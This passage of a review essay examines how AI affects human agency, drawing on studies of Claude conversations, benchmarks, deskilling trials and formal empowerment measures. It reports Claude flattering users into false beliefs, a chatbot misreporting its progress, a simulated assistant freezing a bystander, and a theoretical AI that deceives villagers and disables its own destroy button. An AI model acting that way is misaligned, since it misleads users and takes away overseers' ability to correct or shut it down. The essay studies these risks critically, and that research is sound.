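Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, which means having false beliefs, making value judgments that are not one's own, or acting against one's values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or draft a public comment that does not express her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

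Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure. For value judgments, a user who regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person scores "moderate", and one who trusts only its ethical guidance scores "severe". For actions, a user who hands Claude many decisions in different parts of life scores "severe".

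Severe ratings were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Mild ratings were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. At the severe rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

Conversations on personal topics were more often risky. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, as did about 5% each of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

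False beliefs most often grew when Claude agreed with users. Some users suspected that colleagues or the authorities were spying on them. Claude told them they were right, and they came back with a larger conspiracy. Others asked who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and Claude called their partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". When users had Claude act for them, it typically wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, which the users appear to have sent unchanged. Most of these users had asked for this and seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as giving up their agency voluntarily, and Claude as going along with it.

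In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600 they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some ended relationships because of their new beliefs. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and then told it "it wasn't me". The team found no such signs for value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so, and people with false beliefs don't know they have them.

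### High ratings and a rising trend

The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

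This is a problem for developers, who often use such ratings in training. They commonly build a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, then train the assistant to score well with it. Sharma and colleagues gave one such model up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected the replies it scored highest. These were about as likely to be disempowering as Claude's replies in general. Training with this model would probably not have made the problem much worse, as training on raw ratings might, but it would not have fixed the problem either.

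Over the year, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot fully explain the rise. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase may have contributed. People may also have become more willing to confide in an AI. Or users may have sent fewer complaints about obvious mistakes as models made fewer of them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations among the ratings. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

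All these figures describe one company's product, and outsiders cannot check the conversations behind them. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which held the data, but their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud did not. The team published its rating instructions, so other developers could repeat the study. Claude models also rated the conversations. Over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale they could still have rated many "moderate" cases as "severe", which matters when severe cases are so rare.

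The study also counts only harm. It has no rating for a conversation that corrected a false belief or helped someone act on her values, so it cannot show whether Claude narrows people's choices on balance. A defender of delegation would also see some of what it counts as potential harm as an exercise of agency. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. But a user who deliberately let Claude make decisions in many parts of her life, within limits and with a way to take back control, could get the same "severe" rating as one who fell into the habit without choosing it, because a single transcript rarely shows the difference.

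### What daily users say they gain

People who use AI every day, however, often describe a stronger sense that they can shape their own lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, and the main participants reported this effect more often than any other. These participants recorded short videos about their use of chatbots, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work.

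They described five kinds of gains: in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and dealing with institutions. One man used a photograph and a chatbot to identify the part he needed to fix a door. In a clear case of AI expanding someone's choice, a parent in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge whether the clinicians treating their son were any good.

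Gains in dealing with institutions were the least common. Even if AI made participants more capable individually, most did not feel any more able to influence the job market, their government or the development of AI, and a German actor spoke of powerlessness.

People can also be wrong when they feel they have agency. This is a concern because Sharma and colleagues found that people kept approving of conversations that had misled them. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, mostly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. If it did, it helped her far more than a presentation could have, but her case also shows that continued use is poor evidence of good performance.

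Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. They deliberately recruited keen users, which leaves out people who tried AI and gave it up, and interviewed them before AI agents were widespread. Google funded the work and employed several of the researchers. Some participants also had doubts. Travis, who was delighted with AI's help in analysing data, noticed himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

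People whose lives were least stable gained the most. Angela was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her adviser, her nutritionist and her "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with a settled life and plenty of friends, used AI for paperwork and noticed only small gains.

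This complicates the findings on Claude, because Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment the more vulnerable a user seemed. The people with most to gain from an AI adviser may also be the easiest for it to mislead. Angela may have got clear advice that nobody else was there to give, or the chatbot may have agreed with a one-sided description of her partner and her manager. A rater could not tell which happened from her transcripts alone, and her own account is not enough to tell either.

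Confidence mattered as well. Lila assumed anything ChatGPT wrote was better than her own work, so she revised the same emails over and over and blamed herself for wasting time. Teddy, a salesman who trusted his own judgment, switched to a rival chatbot when his usual one got stuck.

### Testing whether assistants support agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) directly tested 25 AI assistant models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. They had one language model write thousands of user messages and kept the 500 best and most varied for each behaviour. Another model scored each reply, starting from 10 points and subtracting points for each fault on a list.

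| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
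| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

A typical reply to someone facing a life decision expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. A student who asked for guidance without the answer usually got a worked method that ended with the answer. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values, averaging 25.1%. They tended to steer people back towards conventional benefits.

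Newer models were not consistently better. Twelve older models scored under 10% on asking clarifying questions, while the latest ones tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. But on maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and Claude 4 models 12% to 24%. That drop roughly coincided with the rise in potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. The two may be connected, but a single release would not explain a rise that continued over several months.

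The scores depend on contestable judgments about what agency requires. A model loses points for making a major decision that a user has asked it to make, and someone who defends delegation could object that this stops people from using their agency as they like. Human raters did not agree closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, each rater's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, and the AI marker's agreement with the human average was 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target. An assistant that maximised them might answer every request with a question. The tests also use only single messages, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

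### What happens when the AI is switched off

Experiments on skill can show more about causes than conversation logs can, though the best-known medical study was not an experiment. In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, doctors in randomised trials consistently detect more adenomas with AI assistance, but nobody knows yet whether detecting more very small growths saves lives.

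In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how the same doctors performed without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the figures for 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%).

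A fall of that size would matter to patients, but seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could explain it, because nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills through using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since examined the question in a prospective trial that includes doctors with different levels of experience.

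The evidence on students is stronger. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with an ordinary chatbot, a second with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, the ordinary chatbot group solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, and the hints group solved 127% more. All the pupils then took a test without AI. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17% worse than the textbook group, while the hints group did about as well as the textbook group.

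Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils with the ordinary chatbot used it as a crutch. The hints prevented the harm, but pupils who got them learned no more than pupils with a textbook, despite doing far better in practice. A pupil who judged the hints by her practice results would have greatly overestimated how much she had learned. The 2023 trial used chatbots based on GPT-4, so today's tutors may do better.

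More recent experiments found a similar effect within a single session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading comprehension test in which 85 people had help from an AI that was then taken away, and 83 had no help. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, the first group solved 76% on average and the second 89%, and the first group also skipped more problems. Earlier experiments in the series, including with maths, had similar results. One session is too short for anyone to forget how to read closely, so the first group had probably become less willing to struggle with a problem, or had missed some practice.

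AI can affect people's judgment as well as their skills. Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that talking to a flattering AI about a real conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe a 2023 experiment in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. The participants made errors that matched the AI's bias, and they kept making more errors than other people after the help stopped. They lost accuracy without losing any options, and may have thought their judgment was entirely their own.

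### When losing a skill matters

Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's control over her life. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Buijsman and colleagues make a similar point about programmers, who may write worse code alone but achieve more of what they want with an AI.

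By this standard, the Polish doctors' loss would matter if they still had to work without the AI or check its findings. The Turkish pupils' loss matters if the maths is a step towards something else they will need. For comparison, most adults can safely let their mental arithmetic decline because calculators are reliable and serious errors are easy to spot, but children still learn it because it gives them a feel for numbers.

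However, Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, not by what she could do in another. On their definition, someone who could not manage without GPS loses nothing until it fails. If agency is an ability, as in ordinary usage, she may already have lost some of it, even if relying on GPS was worthwhile. People also can't easily predict which skills they will need. Someone who lets an AI word every difficult message may discover only in a face-to-face argument that she was relying on it to work out what to say.

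### Decision support that keeps people competent

Buijsman and colleagues think good design can prevent much of this harm. They divide autonomy within a field into competence (the ability to make informed judgments) and authenticity (having values that are really one's own).

AI systems threaten people's competence because they seldom give any sign that they are failing. People can see when a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient has failed to hold their breath during a scan. But an AI can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so its users don't know when to stop and think. Buijsman and colleagues cite tests in which current methods of explaining an AI's output did not help people accept more of its right answers or reject more of its wrong ones.

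They recommend warnings instead. Software can detect when a case is unlike those the AI learned from and warn the user. It can also show facts the AI didn't use. NarxCare, which predicts whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted, looks at all the medicines they have bought, which can include painkillers for a pet. If the software marked prescriptions from vets, a doctor could see that a patient with a sick dog was not an addict.

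How people and AI divide the work also matters, because people are bad at watching for rare mistakes, and someone whose job is to correct an AI gets little practice at the task itself. Buijsman and colleagues prefer to give the person and the AI separate work. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI examined the images independently, and patients went for further tests if either raised a concern. This arrangement detected more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, took less work, and let the radiologist keep practising. It also fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI do better together when they handle different parts of a task.

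Some work, such as writing code with an AI, is hard to divide in this way. For this work, Buijsman and colleagues suggest practicing regularly without the AI, as pilots train to maintain their skills. They know of no evidence yet on whether this works for people who use AI.

None of these measures will help much if disagreeing with the AI is too risky. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences, so a doctor may see the warning about the dog and still refuse the prescription.

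Authenticity is harder to protect, because people may not notice that their values are changing. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI biased towards one side. The writers' stated opinions moved towards the AI's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and only 30% noticed when it contradicted them. Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction", small obstacles that make users stop and reflect. They also want AI to adapt to each user's values, especially for people outside the West, because the values in leading models are largely Western.

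The second proposal could backfire. An assistant that adapts to whatever its user seems to think will agree when she says her neighbours are plotting against her. It would need to accept her values while challenging her beliefs, but people often express both together. A woman who calls her husband toxic is making a claim about how he behaves and judging what she should put up with. Friction could also lose a company customers, because users seem to like agreeable conversations and may leave for a competitor that doesn't interrupt them with questions.

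### How people use AI, and how much

The best evidence that the kind of use matters comes from the Turkish trial. Both groups with AI had the same number of sessions, but only the group whose chatbot gave answers did worse on the test. A limit on screen time would have restricted both chatbots equally. Software development was the most common use of Claude and one of the least risky. This may be partly because bad code usually fails when someone runs it, while a wrong judgment about someone's partner may never be discovered.

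The amount of use may also matter. Users who seemed dependent on Claude had more risky conversations, but some had become dependent because their other sources of support had collapsed. None of these studies varied how much people used AI while keeping the kind of use the same.

Present evidence suggests that AI is more likely to widen people's choices when they still do the part of a task they will later have to do alone, when they ask for information or options instead of a verdict, when its mistakes come to light quickly, and when they have enough confidence or enough other people around them to question it. Only the first condition has been tested in a large randomised trial. The evidence for the others comes mainly from patterns in conversations and interviews, and they could turn out to be less important.

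System A, which only informs Mara and leaves the decision to her, could therefore still narrow her choice. If she asked it every night whether she was right to put her work first, and it always agreed, she might sign the consent form without seriously considering the other treatment. She would be better able to choose if she instead asked what a typical week on each treatment would be like and checked the answers with her doctor.

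## Can human agency be measured well enough to serve as an AI's objective?

Engineers usually train an AI by giving it a number to increase, so an AI can pursue human agency only if somebody turns agency into a number. Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark produces such a number, but only for single replies. Mitelut's penalty formula assumes that someone already knows how much each goal contributes to a person's agency. Other researchers have tried to calculate agency from what a person could do in a situation and what would follow.

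### How much a person's actions can change

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that they called "empowerment". They treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, that carries information from a person's actions to the states that follow. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the definition:

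empowerment = the maximum of *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the state they lead to, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is to someone who does not know what the person did, and the second measures how uncertain it remains once they know. The maximum is over all the probabilities the person could assign to her possible action sequences.

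When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone in a hallway with four unlocked doors to four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two doors lead to the same room, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If all the doors are locked, she has 0 bits.

### Assistants that do not guess the goal

Du and colleagues used this measure to train assistants. Earlier assistants usually inferred a person's goal from her behaviour and then helped her reach it, which fails if the inference is wrong. In the paper's main example, a robot operates four doors, A to D, and a person wants to go through C. A robot that wrongly infers that she wants B opens only that door, whereas one that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she would not fit through it, and D because it leads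 to the same place as C.

They also compared the two approaches in a simulation in which heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that inferred her goal always succeeded if it had two candidate goals and one was right. It succeeded only 55% of the time if neither candidate was right, and 50% of the time if it treated every square as a candidate. Sometimes it put a block on the square she was trying to reach. She then stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing new. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but she took 4.8 steps on average to reach her goal, compared with 2.6 when the goal-inferring assistant had two candidates and one was right.

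Du and colleagues were also interested in who does the work. If heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry her to the other end. She gets there either way, but she can turn round or stop halfway only if the robot clears the path. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to clear it.

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead used "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actual behavior affects the future, rather than how much she could affect it by behaving differently. An AI can learn to estimate this from experience. In a simulated kitchen where an AI assistant and a simulated human cook had to pass each other ingredients, the team scored 91 with this kind of assistant, 69 with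 one that acted at random, and 39 with one that inferred the cook's goals.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, increasing effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on how well people achieve their goals on average. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. The guarantee doesn't extend to any particular person. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday afterwards, and that nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

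### Finishing only what is predictable

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Such assistants often suggest a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to end its suggestions where the programmer would have a real decision to make.

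To do this, they cut finished programs at random points and had a language model estimate how likely each next piece of text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next three words each have a probability of 0.9. Their combined probability is 0.73, so the assistant learns to write them. If the fourth word has a probability of 0.5, the combined probability falls to 0.36, and the assistant learns to leave that word to the programmer.

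Another language model, playing the programmer, solved competition problems nearly three times as often with assistants trained in this way as with conventionally trained ones. Eighteen people then tried one of these assistants and an untrained one that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Fourteen said they would enjoy the new assistant more in practice. The participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

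The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted roughly 17. The other made about 333, of which they accepted roughly 21. People apparently preferred slightly less help with far fewer interruptions. The study therefore supports assistants that stop early, but it cannot show that people liked this one because it left the decisions to them. It was also small and used only competition-style problems.

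The method assumes that a programmer loses nothing by not writing predictable text. This follows from effective empowerment, because an action that everyone could foresee carries no information. The assumption is reasonable for closing brackets but poor for people's lives. A devout patient's refusal of a blood transfusion may be completely predictable and still be the most important decision she ever makes. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could infer when a person "would predictably take an action" and take it automatically. System B does this to Mara. Klyubin's original measure avoids this problem because it counts what a person could do, however predictable her choice is.

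### A measure based on goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure based on how many goals a person could attain, which is close to Sen's idea of capability. The AI needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make. It forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants.

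The measure starts with the chance that a person would attain a given goal, *C*. A goal is any condition the world could be in, such as Mara being at work next spring. *C* is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise, it is the average value of *C* one step later, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1. If the discount is 0.9 and Mara is certain to reach a goal in three steps, *C* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

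Next, they combine the chances for all her possible goals into her individual power, *I*:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^*z* + *C*₂^*z* + … + *C*ₙ^*z*)

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions they think any good measure should meet. One is that goals she can't reach should make no difference. Another is that if her life has two unconnected parts, her overall power should be the sum of her power in each, which is why the formula has a logarithm. A third is that reliable options should count for more than unreliable ones, which requires the exponent *z* to be greater than 1 (they suggest 2).

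With an exponent of 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin leads to two different outcomes, she has a 50% chance of getting whichever of the four outcomes she aims for. Her power is then log₂(4 × ½²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Klyubin's measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because she chooses between two options in each. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham describe the difference as a preference for reliability.

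The exponent has a less attractive consequence. If one outcome is certain whatever she does, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, while if a coin that she can't influence decides between two outcomes, she has log₂(2 × ½²) = −1 bit. She has no choice in either case, yet an AI could raise her score by replacing the coin with a fixed result. (These examples count only outcomes that are still undecided. The 2026 definition also includes at least one goal that is already met, which keeps scores from being negative but leaves the order of these cases the same.)

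### Favouring people with the least power

The third step combines everyone's power into a total, *P*, using a number *w* that sets how strongly the AI should favour people who have little:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−*wI*₁) + 2^(−*wI*₂) + …)

If *w* is 1 and all options are certain, a person with *n* options adds 1/*n* to the sum in brackets, and a smaller sum means a higher *P*. If two people have two options each, each person has 1 bit and the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the first person is left with only one option, she adds 1. The second person still adds something however many options he gains, so the sum stays above 1 and no gain to him can make up for her loss.

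This protection weakens as the number of people who gain increases. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one loses her choice and the other two go from two options to five, the sum becomes 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, which the AI would count as an improvement. If a million other people had 1 bit each, a gain of two millionths of a bit for each would justify taking away her last choice. *w* would have to be about 20 to rule this out no matter how much those million people gained. But then someone with 2 bits would count for about a millionth as much as someone with 1 bit, and the AI would almost ignore everyone except the people with the least power.

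The last steps extend the measure over time and across uncertain futures. More parameters set how much weight the AI gives to later years, how strongly it avoids periods when people have little power, and how averse it is to risk. The AI then favours higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because they expect the measure to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximised the score might sacrifice them.

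The conditions determine the formulas but not their parameters. Somebody has to decide how much one person's last choice is worth compared with small gains to many others, which is a moral judgment that data can't settle.

### What such an AI would do

System A scores clearly higher on this measure in Mara's case. If she decides for herself and has a 90% chance of getting whichever treatment she wants, her power is log₂(2 × 0.9²), or about 0.7 bits. If the AI books one treatment and she can't undo it, she has 0 bits. The AI would leave the decision to her even if it could forecast her choice perfectly, because it doesn't use such forecasts. By contrast, System B in the earlier example based on Russell's model stopped asking once it was confident enough of the answer.

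This changes if Mara is likely to make mistakes. When her chance of getting the treatment she wants falls below about 71%, 2 × *C*² is less than 1 and her power is negative. The AI would then score higher by making the decision itself, whichever treatment it picked. It could score higher still by explaining the options until she could choose reliably. But if she were too ill to take in an explanation, an AI meant to protect her agency would choose for her without considering what she wanted.

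Heitzig and Potham prove a result about how many options such an AI would offer. They describe a person's reliability with a number β, which is 0 if she picks at random and rises as she gets better at picking what she wants. With an exponent of 2, the best number of options is about *e*^β − 1. If β is 2, that is about six:

| Options offered | Chance of picking the one she wants | Power in bits |
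|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.6 |
| 400 | 2% | −2.9 |

An assistant that maximised Klyubin's measure would show a renter all four hundred flats, whereas one using this formula would show her about six. But with a list of the length the formula recommends, she would pick something other than what she wants in 40% of cases. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing lunch but not for choosing a flat. The formula also assumes that people get steadily worse at choosing as the list gets longer, but in experiments on choice overload, long lists caused trouble only under certain conditions.

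A second result concerns how often the AI should ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives or confirms an order wrongly 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm once and starts again when her answers conflict, this rises to 0.964. If it asks twice, the figure falls to 0.958, because the extra delay lowers it more than the avoided mistakes raise it. The AI therefore asks once and then obeys. It would never refuse indefinitely, because then she could not attain the goal.

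This gives an AI a reason to keep checking with people even as it gets better at predicting them. But the calculation assumes that a person's mistakes are independent. Someone who confirms everything without reading it, as people do with cookie notices, would make the same mistake twice, and the AI's question would not catch it.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to make binding promises about its behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. They are less certain about its other likely behaviour, some of which looks paternalistic. If a climber asked for equipment that might get her killed, the AI would weigh what the equipment would let her do now against what she could no longer do if she died. It would supply the equipment only if it thought she would probably be safe.

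### Harm to other people's agency

An assistant that increases one person's agency can reduce someone else's. If it books every good meeting room for a manager, for instance, her colleagues have no good place to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds. Each world was a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and contained a user, an assistant that served only the user, and a bystander with their own goals. The team measured the bystander's effective empowerment three steps ahead and compared it with the level under an assistant that acted at random.

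The bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the worlds, depending on what the assistant was trying to do and what it was able to do:

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

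The highest figure comes from an assistant that inferred the user's goal. It repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The assistant that maximised empowerment had little reason to freeze the bystander, but only because the researchers had it assume that the bystander moved at random. It still harmed the bystander. In one world, it pushed a box towards the square the bystander wanted and, because it could not pull the box back, stayed on that square for the rest of the run.

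Some of this harm came from failing to help. In one world, the bystander started out trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit, and the assistant learned to leave them there. Yang and colleagues count this as a loss because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. Someone who thinks an assistant owes strangers only non-interference would not count it. The percentages record how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much. They are evidence that the problem arises easily, but not of how common it would be in an office or a hospital.

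Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 worlds where the user-only version had harmed the bystander, the new version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user achieved significantly less. Heitzig and Potham's total includes everyone and favours whoever has least, so it should protect a trapped bystander better than a simple sum. But the AI would need a model of everyone its actions might affect, including people it never meets.

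### False beliefs and the off-switch

One risk Heitzig and Potham identify in their own proposal is that the AI might deceive people about each other. Suppose a village's fishers would each respect a catch limit if they thought the others would, but each correctly suspects that the others will cheat. An AI could tell every fisher that the rest had promised to comply. If they believed this lie, the fish would recover and everyone could attain more of their goals, which would raise their scores.

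Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own model. But they also say it is unclear whether manipulating those beliefs is undesirable, because the AI would do it only when it increased people's power overall. Anyone who values autonomy as well as agency should disagree, because the fishers no longer govern their lives by their own reasons, even though they have gained options.

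The AI might also resist being switched off. In the model, it can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working button gives people one more choice, worth 1 bit, but if they press it they lose the AI's help. People can restart the AI after pausing it, but destroying it is permanent, so in most cases the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. In a numerical example, people have 90 bits of power without the AI and 100 with it. If there is a real chance that they would destroy it, the AI disables the destroy button, and it leaves the pause button working only if it expects them to press it less than about one time in eleven.

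The more useful the AI is, the more reason it has to disable both buttons. It uses its own model of what helps people to estimate what they would lose without it, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong and the AI is harming people, it would still calculate that they were better off with it running.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupted and start to reduce people's power. This might give the AI a reason to keep people from becoming too dependent on it and to leave the destroy button working. They do not calculate how large the assumed chance would have to be. Until somebody does, their AI needs a separate shutdown rule, just as an AI built around Mitelut's formula would.

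### Whether the options matter

All these measures count possibilities regardless of which ones people care about. Suppose Mara can paint her room in any of fifty colours, and can also live near her daughter. If each option counts as one goal she can reach with certainty, she has log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits. If she could no longer live near her daughter, she would have log₂ 50 = 5.64. If the shop instead stopped selling half the colours, she would have log₂ 26 = 4.70. Losing 25 colours would therefore lower her score more than thirty times as much as losing the option to live near her daughter.

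Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort the result, since people can divide some goals into far more variations than others. They consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead of using a list. But the result would then depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world, and paint would still get too much weight if the model included many shades of it.

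Weighting each goal by how likely people are to have it would be better. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a way to combine their approach with one that learns what people want. The AI could give living near family more weight than a particular shade of green because many more people care about living near family. But this brings back the guessing that these measures were meant to avoid. If the weights came from surveys, the AI would give unusual goals little weight, even for the people who have them. If they came from Mara's own behaviour, the AI could again be wrong about her.

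### Whether the values are her own

Counting all goals equally partly addresses Mitelut's worry that an AI will make people want whatever is easiest to provide. An AI that scores people by what they could attain gains nothing directly by changing what they want. If it persuaded Mara to give up painting, her score would stay the same because she would still be able to paint.

For the same reason, the measure cannot detect the harm if somebody does change her values. Hill's Deferential Wife could score highly if she had money, education and a husband who would let her do as she liked. So could a user whose chatbot had spent years flattering her into deferring to it. Effective empowerment does account for how people actually behave, but it does not distinguish a habit someone has chosen from one she was manipulated into, so both measures capture agency but not autonomy.

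Autonomy seems hard to add to the formula because the AI would need to know how Mara came to have her values and whether she would stand by them if she understood their origins. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters. The AI would also have to judge its own influence on her.

### Using the measure as a limit

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure is still theoretical. They proved their results about menus, confirmation and buttons in toy models with few people and actions, and they leave large-scale estimation and testing to later work. Their predictions about how a general-purpose AI would behave are therefore hypotheses, even where the mathematics is sound. They also ask independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

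The evidence so far supports using these measures in narrow tasks where the options are clear and mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting code, but it does not support making one of them the sole objective of an AI that affects people's health, families or government. In those areas, the results would depend mostly on the list of goals and the parameters, and nobody has a reliable way to set them.

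A more modest use of a measure of agency would be to limit what an AI may do. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that works out what its user wants and helps her get it, but may take only actions that are not expected to reduce people's long-term power below its present level. For this, the measure would only have to detect large losses of power, such as those from a plan that left a whole town dependent on one supplier. It would not have to rank paint colours against daughters correctly.

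Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a strict limit of this kind can be impossible to satisfy. In Mara's case, it would forbid every course of action, as an unlimited penalty in Mitelut's formula would. The designers could instead compare each action with what would happen if the AI did not act. They would then have to decide what counts as not acting, which is difficult once people rely on the AI's help.

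## Can people keep collective control, and would losing it be bad?

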